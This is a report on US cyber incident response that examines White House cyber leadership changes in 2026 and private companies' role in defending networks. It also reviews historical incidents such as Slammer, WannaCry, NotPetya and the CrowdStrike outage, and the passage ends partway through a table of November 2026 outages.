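
Sean Cairncross became national cyber director in August 2025. He had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and had run a federal foreign aid agency, but had no technical background. He oversaw the national cybersecurity strategy that the White House published in March 2026 (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). Congress made this work central to the job, since the director reviews agencies' budgets against the strategy. His office also started pilot programmes to help water utilities in Texas and rural hospitals in South Carolina defend their networks.

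AI took up much of Sean Cairncross's last year as national cyber director. According to *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026), he helped shape a June executive order that asked leading AI companies to submit new models for voluntary government testing before release. He was also due to help lead a working group tracking a nonbinding security commitment the major labs had signed. Over the summer he held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders, after Commerce Department export controls had effectively removed the company's models from the internet. He argued that security measures should not slow AI development.

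Geller reported that Cairncross lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security. In October, Trump chose Clayton to lead AI policy, and Cairncross appeared increasingly sidelined from AI policy discussions, according to Cameron and Volz's New York Times report, *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down* (2026). Cairncross's policy chief, Thomas Lind, had left in June and later joined OpenAI.

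Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November, in the middle of a run of technology failures that had briefly grounded commercial flights and disrupted an NSA network. Accounts of why he left conflict:

- **He chose to go.** Two sources told Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January.
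- **Trump removed him.** A person close to the White House said Trump "fully supported firing" him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House cyber director Sean Cairncross 'fired' by Donald Trump*. Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for his exit on the ground that he lacked the credentials, wrote Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*.

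Both accounts of the departure could be partly true, since officials often agree on a polite explanation for a forced exit. Either way, the president can remove the director at any time, and the statute mostly gives the director power to advise and coordinate. Those powers have little effect once agency heads see that the president is listening to someone else.

### One person, three offices

Trump first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director, but within days he decided to nominate her for the permanent job instead. The same person cannot be both the nominee and the acting holder of a post (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*), so Clayton became acting director and Davies his senior adviser.

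Trump sent her nomination to the Senate on 30 November, according to webindia123's *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate* (2026). The Senate had not confirmed her by early December, and Clayton still held the post. If senators do not vote before this Congress ends in early January, her nomination will normally lapse, and Trump would have to resubmit it to a Democratic-controlled Senate.

Clayton became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026. Since October he has also led the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that Clayton had already worked closely with the National Security Council, the NSA and the cyber director's office through his AI role.

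Holding these posts together could help with a long-standing problem in incident response, which is getting classified intelligence to the people who need it. The post of National Cyber Director carries no power to declassify, but under the executive order on classified information, the Director of National Intelligence can order the declassification of intelligence after consulting the agency that produced it. In the water utility case, Clayton could consult CISA and the NSA, decide that 40 towns needed the list of hostile servers, and release it the same day, which no earlier National Cyber Director could have done.

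He has also become the administration's one recognisable spokesman. During the November failures he told Congress that they appeared to have unrelated technical causes, and the following Sunday he repeated on television that they were neither coordinated nor the work of a foreign state. He declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. He may have had good reasons, but other organisations would want to know about an attack on the FBI, and intelligence chiefs usually prefer to say less.

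The bigger risk is that he now has to settle disputes in which he has a stake. His own office leads intelligence support, so if CISA wants to publish something that would expose an intelligence source, he would have to coordinate the agencies while also protecting that source. He might well decide fairly, and CISA could still appeal to the National Security Council's committees, but it would have some reason to doubt his impartiality. Companies may also be slower to confide in a cyber office whose head oversees the intelligence agencies.

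Concern about this kind of concentration led Congress to bar the Director of National Intelligence from also heading the CIA or any other intelligence agency. That ban does not cover the cyber director's office, which is not an intelligence agency.

A serious attack using AI tools would require Clayton to brief the president on the intelligence, coordinate the agencies and run the AI task force, all on the same day and with a smaller cyber office than his predecessors had. A senior administration official told Sabin that the arrangement will last only until the Senate confirms Davies, and that Clayton's other two jobs overlap with cybersecurity anyway.

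A former senior cyber official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team." That is an exaggeration, since Clayton and CISA's acting director are both at work, but the intelligence office and the cyber director's office have each had three heads since the spring of 2026. One of the intelligence office's heads, Bill Pulte, led the federal housing finance agency at the same time.

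### Does a single coordinator speed up the response?

Nobody seems to have measured how White House leadership affects the speed of agency coordination. The best available substitute is to compare how quickly agencies coordinated in four major incidents with who held the relevant White House posts at the time.

| Incident | White House cyber posts | When the agencies formed a joint team |
|---|---|---|
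| SolarWinds, 2020 | No coordinator and no National Cyber Director | Three days after CISA's emergency directive |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Neuberger only | Within ten days of Microsoft's announcement |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Neuberger only | The same day |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Neuberger and a National Cyber Director | At least three months after investigators started work |

The table does not support the commission's expectation that a director would bring speed. The slowest start came when the White House had the most cyber officials, but four cases are too few to show that more officials slow a response. Any White House would also have moved faster on a fuel shortage than on secret spying. The defence of the 2018 midterm elections, which went comparatively well, began only months after Bolton abolished the coordinator's post.

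The Exchange response is the best evidence for a strong coordinator, because the White House used its position to bring in private companies. But that happened before there was a National Cyber Director.

Once these incidents were under way, a coordinator could not have fixed the causes of most of the serious delays, such as missing logs. CISA also did not need a coordinator's help to order agencies to disconnect Orion. A coordinator probably helps most when several departments must agree, for example on releasing classified information or evicting an intruder the FBI is still watching. If an incident spread in minutes, the departments would have no time to meet, and they would depend on whatever the president had already approved.

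## How much of the defence do private companies run?

Private companies do most of the daily work of defending American networks, and in some large incidents they have led the containment too. Nobody seems to have measured their share. They own most of the networks, write the software that runs on them, and employ many of the people who investigate break-ins, such as the FireEye team that found the back door in Orion. They also don't need a decision from the White House, so a software company can act on its own product within hours, sometimes minutes.

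### What a large company can do

Microsoft builds its antivirus software, Defender, into Windows, so its analysts receive reports from a huge number of machines. If an unfamiliar program starts erasing disks in one country, they can write a signature (a description that lets Defender recognise the program) and send it to customers everywhere. Google, Amazon and the larger security firms can protect their own customers in similar ways. No agency can see into so many machines, because the government generally needs consent or a court's permission to look inside private networks.

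Cloud and email providers can suspend accounts that hackers use. They don't need a warrant, because their terms of service allow it.

Companies can also go to civil court. Microsoft sues hackers it usually cannot name and asks a judge to act before they hear of the case. The judge can order American hosting firms to disconnect the hackers' servers, or order web address registries to hand over addresses. eWeek reported that by 2018 Microsoft had done this 12 times in two years and shut down 84 fake websites linked to a Russian group it called Strontium. The Justice Department can seize servers too, but a company with good lawyers can go to court without waiting for prosecutors.

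Updates help only the owners who install them. In January 2009, when a worm was already exploiting a flaw in Windows, the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the critical patch Microsoft had released for it the previous October.

### Conficker, 2008 to 2009

Conficker, a worm that copied itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, appeared in late November 2008. SRI International, a research institute, saw attempted infections on its monitoring system rise from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 in 15 hours. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the Department of Homeland Security paid for.

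The worm made each infected machine generate 250 web addresses a day and check them all for new instructions, so its unknown author needed to register only one to send orders. Researchers worked out from the worm's code how it generated the addresses and began registering them first, at times by hand and with their own money.

Volunteers from Microsoft, security firms, universities and the address registries turned this into an organised effort in February 2009. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's address system, waived its fees. The author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across more than 110 country and other top-level domains. The volunteers had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to block these addresses. Nearly all agreed, including China's, and nothing happened on 1 April.

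The longer list was harder to block, but each missed address mattered less. Machines with the older version tried all 250 addresses, so an address the group missed could reach every infected machine that was online that day. Machines with the newer version tried only 500 of the 50,000, so a missed address would reach about 1 per cent of them. The serious mistakes came in March, when the group overlooked at least two addresses on the short list, and nearly a million machines received the newer version.

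The newer version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, which blocking addresses could not prevent. On 8 April the author used that route to install other malicious software for a month. The volunteers can still fairly claim to have kept the author from commanding most of the machines, although nobody knows what the author would have done with them. They failed to clean up the infections, and at least five million computers were still infected when The Rendon Group interviewed the volunteers. Nobody had identified the author by then.

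Federal agencies contributed little to the Conficker Working Group. An FBI representative attended the founding meeting, and federal money paid for the SRI research the group relied on, so one volunteer's description of the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge" is too harsh. Information mostly flowed from the group to the government, and in May 2009 President Obama criticised the "disorganized response to Conficker". The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members and let them review the draft, so its account gives the volunteers' version of events.

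An agency with today's powers could have helped with some of this. The FBI would now lead the search for Conficker's author, and CISA could order civilian agencies to patch their systems. The volunteers did best at getting foreign registries to block addresses, which neither agency could have ordered. But they were tired, as many had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night. Several told the interviewers that the group had not prepared for a long effort.

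### Trickbot, 2020

Trickbot was a network of infected computers that Russian-speaking criminals controlled remotely. It had infected more than a million devices since 2016, and gangs used it to spread ransomware. Before the November 2020 election, officials feared that someone would use it to lock up voter registration systems.

On 22 September and again on 1 October, someone with inside access told machines infected with Trickbot to disconnect from the criminals' servers. The same party added millions of fake victims to the criminals' database, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). On 9 October The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command was responsible. By then Microsoft and the financial industry's information-sharing centre had started a case in a Virginia federal court, arguing partly that Trickbot infringed Microsoft's copyright. Microsoft announced the resulting court order on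 12 October.

Microsoft and Cyber Command do not appear to have coordinated their actions against the TrickBot botnet. CyberScoop's *Cyber Command, Microsoft take action against TrickBot botnet before Election Day* reports that Microsoft and ESET, a Slovak security firm that helped it, said their effort was separate from the government's. In *Microsoft takes down a risk to the election*, Sanger and Perlroth (2020) described Microsoft finding that the United States was also acting against TrickBot. Within the government, Homeland Security officials advised Cyber Command on when to strike, an anonymous source told CyberScoop. Cyber Command did not comment, so private contact with Microsoft remains possible.

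The lack of coordination did no known harm, but it was risky. Microsoft had to tell a judge which servers Trickbot was using. If Cyber Command had scared the criminals into switching servers that week, Microsoft's list would have been out of date by the time the judge signed the order.

*An update on disruption of Trickbot* (Microsoft, 2020) reports that the company had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified by 18 October. Microsoft went back to court as new servers appeared, and once had one offline in under three hours. Proofpoint (2020) included an assessment that the two operations had only a short-term effect. Both accounts are probably right, because Microsoft was counting servers, which criminals can replace. It had aimed to keep the criminals busy until election day, and Cyber Command also expected them to recover.

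Cyber Command's part was the more unusual. Chesney (2020), in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot*, thought it was the first time the command had disrupted a non-state group outside a war. A Lawfare analysis proposed five conditions for such operations: an imminent threat, severe harm, a focus overseas, a nation-state adversary, and use of the military only as close to a last resort. The Trickbot operation fails at least the fourth on a plain reading, because criminals ran Trickbot. It is also hard to call the military a last resort when Microsoft was days from getting a court order.

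Microsoft's operation was also more open than the military's. A judge approved it and the company published its results, while the public learned of the military operation from leaks.

### Ukraine, 2022

A few hours before Russian missiles struck on 24 February 2022, Microsoft's analysts detected a new program for destroying data on Ukrainian computers, which they named FoxBlade. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote four days later that the company had warned Ukraine's government at once and had added a signature to its Defender antivirus software within three hours to block the program. Anne Neuberger, at the White House, asked the company to share the details with the Baltic states, Poland and other European countries, according to The New York Times.

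Three hours is very fast, but ESET had found the same program on hundreds of Ukrainian machines the evening before. A signature also protects only computers that run the antivirus software. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used, and Microsoft had no comparable way to stop that.

The slower work of moving government data abroad may have mattered more. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let officials store the data outside the country, and Microsoft and other cloud companies helped move it. An early missile strike hit a government data centre. US Cyber Command had also sent a team to Ukraine that winter to look for intruders, so the defence was never wholly private. Some researchers complained that Microsoft's June 2022 account of the war contained too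 little technical evidence. It is hard to tell how much credit belongs to Microsoft, to Ukraine's experienced defenders, or to Russian mistakes.

### How companies and agencies share what they know

After SolarWinds, CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 so that companies and agencies would have plans and contacts before the next crisis. Its first members included Microsoft, Google, Amazon, AT&T, Verizon and several security firms. In December 2021 they used shared chat channels to exchange findings on a flaw in Log4j, code that thousands of products contained. Members decide what to post, and CISA has no power to make them post more. The collaborative lost many of its contract staff in 2025, which is a problem because it relies mainly on people knowing each other.

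In 2020 the NSA opened a separate Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, mainly for companies that work for the Pentagon. Its analysts can turn foreign intelligence into unclassified warnings and discuss them with a company's engineers. The center also gives smaller defence contractors a free service that blocks known malicious addresses.

Most industries also have an information-sharing and analysis centre, a members' organisation that passes warnings between competitors. Presidents have encouraged these since 1998. The banks' centre is among the strongest, and it joined Microsoft in court over Trickbot. The centre for state and local governments lost its federal funding in 2025 and began to charge for membership. A bill introduced in June 2026 would restore the funding, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

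Large companies can belong to all of these groups, but a town water utility may belong to none, in which case it would learn about an intruder's methods only when CISA publishes them.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies share information more freely when they don't expect to be sued for it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law lets companies monitor networks for threats and share technical signs of an attack with each other and the government. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. The law protects them from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, and exempts what they share from public-records laws. It also limits how regulators can use the information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

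In the water utility case, this law would let the utility's contractor send the intruder's addresses to the other 39 utilities and to CISA. Without it, the contractor could probably still share them, but its lawyers would want to review the decision first.

The cyber information-sharing law expired on 30 September 2025, after ten years, and lapsed for about six weeks. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, later to 30 September, and most recently to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

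Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about how CISA, the agency, acted under President Biden, and has little to do with sharing hackers' addresses. A change in the committee's leadership in 2027 may end the standoff.

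The lapses in the information-sharing law seem to have done less damage than people feared. The Congressional Research Service warned that, without the law, the market for selling security services to other companies "may collapse". Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of security companies that share intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change". Companies that already share intelligence probably have contracts and habits that keep them sharing during a lapse. But Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining, and organisations that never joined are harder to count.

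He also wants Congress to update the definitions. The law does not mention AI, and it does not explicitly cover the equipment that controls physical machinery, such as chlorine pumps. Daniel thought the existing wording arguably covers much of what companies need to share about AI, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on that argument during an attack.

### Who checks the companies?

Critics worry most about accountability when companies act on other people's property. No regulator supervised the Conficker volunteers, who took down websites that looked suspicious. They took down a few legitimate sites by mistake but seem to have restored them quickly. Microsoft can answer that a judge approves its seizures, although the judge usually hears only Microsoft's side because the hackers don't appear. Court approval is a reasonable safeguard for seizing servers, but it doesn't cover a company's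 decisions about which customers to warn first or how frankly to describe its own failures. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined some of those decisions until its members were dismissed.

Commercial interest is a more ordinary problem. Some researchers registered Conficker's addresses to collect lists of infected machines, which could help sell clean-up services. To address this, the volunteers stored the data at Georgia Tech, which competed with none of them, and most companies kept cooperating despite doubts about their rivals. The 2023 theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud was a worse case. The State Department noticed the intruders because it had paid for a more expensive level of logging, and customers on cheaper plans lacked the records that exposed the theft. Microsoft later made more logs available at no extra charge.

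That theft also shows the trouble with depending on a few suppliers. Microsoft sells the government its software, sells it protection for that software, and investigates when hackers get in. Smith told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the review board had found. But agencies still can't easily switch suppliers, because moving a department to another email system takes years.

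A supplier can also change its mind. In September 2022 SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon that it could not pay indefinitely for the satellite internet service Ukraine's army relied on. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, relented within days of the letter becoming public in October, but Ukraine's commanders had no say. A contract that fixes the price and duties in advance would solve part of this problem, and the Pentagon later signed one.

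### Who gets help when responders are full?

Some operators of essential services no longer expect much help from the federal government. In February 2026 a group including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to coordinate better with one another. Its biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*. These companies can afford to do their own planning, which may also help their smaller suppliers, but a large bank's priorities in a crisis will not always match a rural hospital's.

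Private help also ran short in autumn 2026. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp increases in breaches in October, many of them between 30 and 100 per cent. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli firm Sygnia, said that it turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. He gave no totals, so both numbers may be small. One of those victims, an American company, tried to pay its attackers but learned that they were "too busy currently".

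The firms measured different things over different periods, and all of them sell security services, so the figures are rough:

| Firm | What it reported for October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 monthly average |
| Kroll | Up 72 per cent on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27 per cent on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41 per cent on a year earlier, with severe incidents level |
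| Sophos | Flat on a year earlier, though billable hours rose 23 per cent |
| Huntress | Flat on a year earlier |

Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 was wary of the idea that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders. His figures suggest that much of the increase came from minor intrusions. Minor intrusions still take up responders' time, as the extra hours at Sophos may indicate. Palo Alto Networks described an "acute capacity crunch" across the industry.

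Sygnia was refusing new business, and a firm with too few investigators will naturally look after its existing clients first. Software updates reach small customers as quickly as large ones, and some security companies offer free tools to hospitals, campaigns and local governments, but access to investigators is much less equal. A response firm may turn away a water utility that first calls during a bad month, and the utility would then depend on CISA, which is still hiring.

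## Can responders keep up when damage spreads in minutes?

Investigators can help only after someone notices the damage, and some incidents finish spreading before a victim could call them. Four worms and one faulty security update did most of their spreading within hours or days, the fastest within minutes. No government agency stopped any of the five while it was spreading. Officials were more useful beforehand, when they pressed system owners to fix known flaws, and afterwards, when they dealt with the consequences.

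| Event | How fast it spread | What stopped it | What officials did in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Thousands of computers overnight | University programmers wrote patches within two days | Very little |
| Slammer, January 2003 | More than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | Almost nothing was left to infect | Nothing |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries over a weekend | A researcher registered a web address about seven hours after it began | Told owners to patch, which many had not done |
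| NotPetya, June 2017 | Whole company networks within minutes | Companies unplugged machines or had none left to lose | Nothing that limited the spread |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | CrowdStrike withdrew the file | Nothing |

### The Morris worm and a number to call

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and laboratories. The program broke in through flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, and through links between computers set to accept logins from each other without a password. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so many times that the machines became extremely slow.

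The first reports came at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of machines, according to GAO (1989). The usual figure of 6,000 is uncertain. It reportedly comes from an estimate that a tenth of MIT's computers were infected, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated between 1,000 and 3,000.

University programmers did nearly all the work of stopping the 1988 Morris worm. A group at Berkeley had posted patches for both flaws by late Thursday, and most sites were clean by Friday evening. At a review that the NSA hosted the following week, participants concluded that government staff had played a small part.

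Many victims did not know whom to tell. Some disconnected from the internet, which protected them but also cut them off from the fixes Berkeley was sending out online. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice and had no specialist on site who could judge it. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected.

Within two weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Five people ran it and could call on more than 100 specialists. The team gave users one place to report an attack and find a fix, but it could only make recommendations. CISA has much the same relationship with private owners today.

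That was a sensible response to an incident that took two days to clean up. GAO had warned that prosecutors had never used the 1986 computer crime law against this kind of program, but a jury convicted Morris under it in 1990.

### Why nobody could have stopped Slammer

The Slammer worm appeared just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, half past midnight in Washington. It used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which the company had released a patch about six months earlier. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the spread from traffic reaching networks they could monitor, including an unused one at the University of Wisconsin that recorded every stray message.

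Slammer spread quickly because it fit into a single 404-byte message and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its internet connection allowed. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for an answer from each address, and its infections doubled every 37 minutes. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003).

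Starting from one machine, *n* doublings produce 2ⁿ infected machines. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected addresses, and the true total was probably higher. If nothing had slowed the worm, it would have reached that number in well under two and a half minutes:

| Time since the first infection | Doublings | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | 5 | 32 |
| 1 minute 25 seconds | 10 | 1,024 |
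| 2 minutes 16 seconds | 16 | 65,536 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 16.2 | 75,000 |

The real worm took longer to reach more than 90 per cent of its victims, though still less than ten minutes. This was partly because it targeted addresses at random, so as fewer vulnerable machines remained uninfected, it wasted more of its attempts on machines it had already infected. In the standard equation for this kind of growth, that effect alone delays the 90 per cent mark only to about 2 minutes 45 seconds.

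Congestion explains most of the rest. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million copies of the worm a second and competing for the same bandwidth, so new infections barely raised the rate. At that rate, the worm sent as many copies as the internet had addresses, about 4.3 billion, every 78 seconds. Because it chose addresses at random, some received several copies and others none, and reaching 90 per cent of the remaining victims would have taken about three more minutes. The total, about six minutes, is within the researchers' ten minutes.

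An earlier alarm would hardly have helped. If a monitoring centre had noticed Slammer when it reached its thousandth machine, and the worm's growth had not slowed, the centre would have had 53 seconds to understand the problem, agree on a remedy and persuade thousands of network operators to apply it.

Operators responded quickly by normal standards. Within an hour, many were blocking the channel Slammer used. This relieved their congested networks but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Blocking was also unusually easy because little else used that channel. If the worm had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

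Slammer contained no code to damage anything, but its traffic alone disrupted flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals of the 911 service in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work at Slammer's speed. They were right about worms like Slammer, but most worms since then have been slower, which has sometimes left people time to find a weakness.

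### WannaCry and its off switch

WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, began spreading on the morning of Friday 12 May 2017. It entered Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files, locked their contents and demanded payment.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, noticed that each copy of WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it for about $11 to count the infected machines, a technique the Conficker volunteers had also used. New copies shut themselves down when the address answered, so he had accidentally activated an off switch about seven hours after the outbreak began.

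WannaCry's kill switch could not unlock files that the worm had already encrypted. It also failed on networks that kept the worm from reaching the address, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to advise companies not to block it, as a careful administrator normally would. Other people attacked the address to try to knock it offline. The worm's creators could have removed the check with a small code change, so responders can't count on finding one in the next attack.

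Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts and infected nearly 600 doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it with local hospitals, so it was not clear at first who should lead. Hospitals reported the attack to whichever body they thought of, including the local police.

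Some hospitals had switched off their email as a precaution, so staff fell back on telephones and on WhatsApp messages from their own phones. Similarly, sites that disconnected in 1988 cut themselves off from Berkeley's patches. Any plan that tells people to disconnect also needs to give them another way to communicate.

NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m., at about the time Hutchins registered the address. Its emergency plans helped keep care going but could not have slowed the worm. In March and April, the service's digital agency had told hospitals to install the patch that would have protected them, but the health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had complied. Inspectors had assessed the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

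The United States suffered less damage. Homeland Security published a technical alert on the day of the attack, and Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, said the following Monday that no federal systems were affected. PPD-41 probably deserves little credit for the limited damage, because Hutchins registered the address at about 11 a.m. in Washington, before much of the country had been at work for long.

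### One agency on both sides

WannaCry spread using a tool called EternalBlue. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had developed the tool and used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that the tool was its own.

The NSA supplies intelligence and advice to defenders responding to an attack, but it had apparently also made a tool that WannaCry used. While the agency kept the underlying Windows flaw secret, it could use the flaw to spy on foreign targets, and every Windows owner remained exposed to anyone else who found it. Microsoft's Brad Smith compared the leak of the tool to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning it had lost control of the tool, and Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before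 the leak and two months before WannaCry.

That warning probably did more to limit the damage than anything officials did on 12 May, since patched computers resisted the worm. The NSA's calculation depended on keeping the tool secret, and it could not, though a defender of the agency could argue that five years of foreign intelligence was worth a great deal. In November 2017, six months after the outbreak, the White House published the rules it uses to decide whether to disclose such flaws.

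Prevention looks less effective than it is because the worms that spread get most of the attention. In 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could exploit, and the NSA, unusually, publicly urged owners to install the fix. No major worm followed, perhaps because the warning helped, or perhaps because nobody with the skill to write one wanted to.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers used an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to release a worm that researchers named NotPetya. It demanded a ransom but included no working way to recover the files, so its real purpose was destruction.

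NotPetya also used EternalBlue, and it added a method that worked on patched machines. It collected administrators' passwords from a computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines. One unpatched computer could therefore cause a company to lose its whole network. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that NotPetya took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

NotPetya also reached many foreign companies that did business in Ukraine. Bossert put the total damage at about $10 billion. The drug maker Merck lost around $870 million, and FedEx lost about $400 million, mostly at a European delivery company it owned. Both were large firms that could afford good security staff.

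The NotPetya worm cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days while staff handled cargo by hand. According to Greenberg, the worm wiped every copy of the database that controlled access to Maersk's network except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had already taken the machine offline. Staff carried the data to Britain and used it to rebuild the network.

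Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. Britain and the United States did so formally on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. Companies did not need to know the culprit to unplug their machines, so the delay did them little harm at the time. Attribution mattered more later, when insurers refused to pay Merck and the food company Mondelēz, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war.

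American agencies could do little for these companies during the attack, but afterwards the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lent Merck doses of a vaccine from a government stockpile while the company got its factories working again. As in the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, an agency with no particular expertise in hacking eased the shortage the attack had caused.

### The CrowdStrike update

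CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Hackers' methods change constantly, so the company sends Falcon small files of new instructions, often several times a day. This is close to the automatic defence that researchers who studied Slammer had called for.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released a file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack methods. The file contained an error that the company's checks had missed. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows, so when it failed, the whole computer crashed.

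CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. The company told customers in *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) that computers that came online after that time would not be affected. Many office computers in the United States were switched off for the night and so avoided the crash.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 a minute over the 78 minutes, more than the total infections researchers counted for Slammer. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) stressed that this was not a Microsoft incident, though the company helped with repairs. The effects were out of proportion to the share of machines because so many airlines, hospitals and banks used Falcon.

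Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, because they usually crashed again on restarting before they could download the good version. According to GeekWire, the fix was to start each computer in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the file. Often someone had to do this in person, one machine at a time, and type in a long recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

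CISA confirmed that day that the crashes were not caused by an attack and warned that criminals were posing as helpers. Both points were worth making, but they did not change how many machines crashed or how quickly owners repaired them.

CrowdStrike had been sending these files to all its customers at once. It has since promised to send them to a few customers first and widen the release if nothing breaks, which would have caught this error. Most customers will then wait longer for protection, and against a worm as fast as Slammer, even a ten-minute wait would make the new instructions useless. But most attacks are much slower, so releasing in stages seems the better choice, perhaps with an exception for a worm that is already spreading.

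### PPD-41 when there is no attacker

A failure like CrowdStrike's can count as a significant incident under PPD-41, but much of the directive is written for incidents caused by an attacker.

**Asset response** changes least, because a crashed computer needs repair whatever the cause. CISA can still advise owners and work out which industries are exposed. But the company that made the faulty product knows it better than any agency, so CISA would mostly pass on that company's instructions.

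**Threat response** is reduced to determining whether anyone caused the incident on purpose. The FBI is the right agency to do this, but proving that nobody tampered with a system takes longer than finding a fault. Once agents are satisfied that nobody did, they have no one to pursue and no network to seize.

**Intelligence support** also has much less to do. Analysts can mainly check whether a foreign government expected the failure or is trying to exploit it.

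The hardest dispute in the water utility case, over whether to watch the intruder or throw him out, doesn't arise if there is no intruder. But nobody knows in the first hour whether there is one. Restarting a crashed machine may wipe the only evidence of an attack, but preserving it may keep a hospital offline because of a software bug. For a widespread failure, restoring service first and keeping copies of a few affected machines for investigators seems a reasonable compromise.

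The directive's coordinating bodies could also be useful in incidents that involve no attacker. For instance, a coordination group is supposed to keep public statements consistent, which the government badly needed in November 2026.

### The November 2026 outages

Over six days, several large systems failed one after another. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, gathered the owners' explanations:

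| Date | What failed | The owner's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email service, worldwide | A hidden defect from a July fix, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14 per cent of capacity already offline |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications | Work on a new router in Arkansas flooded the network with data |
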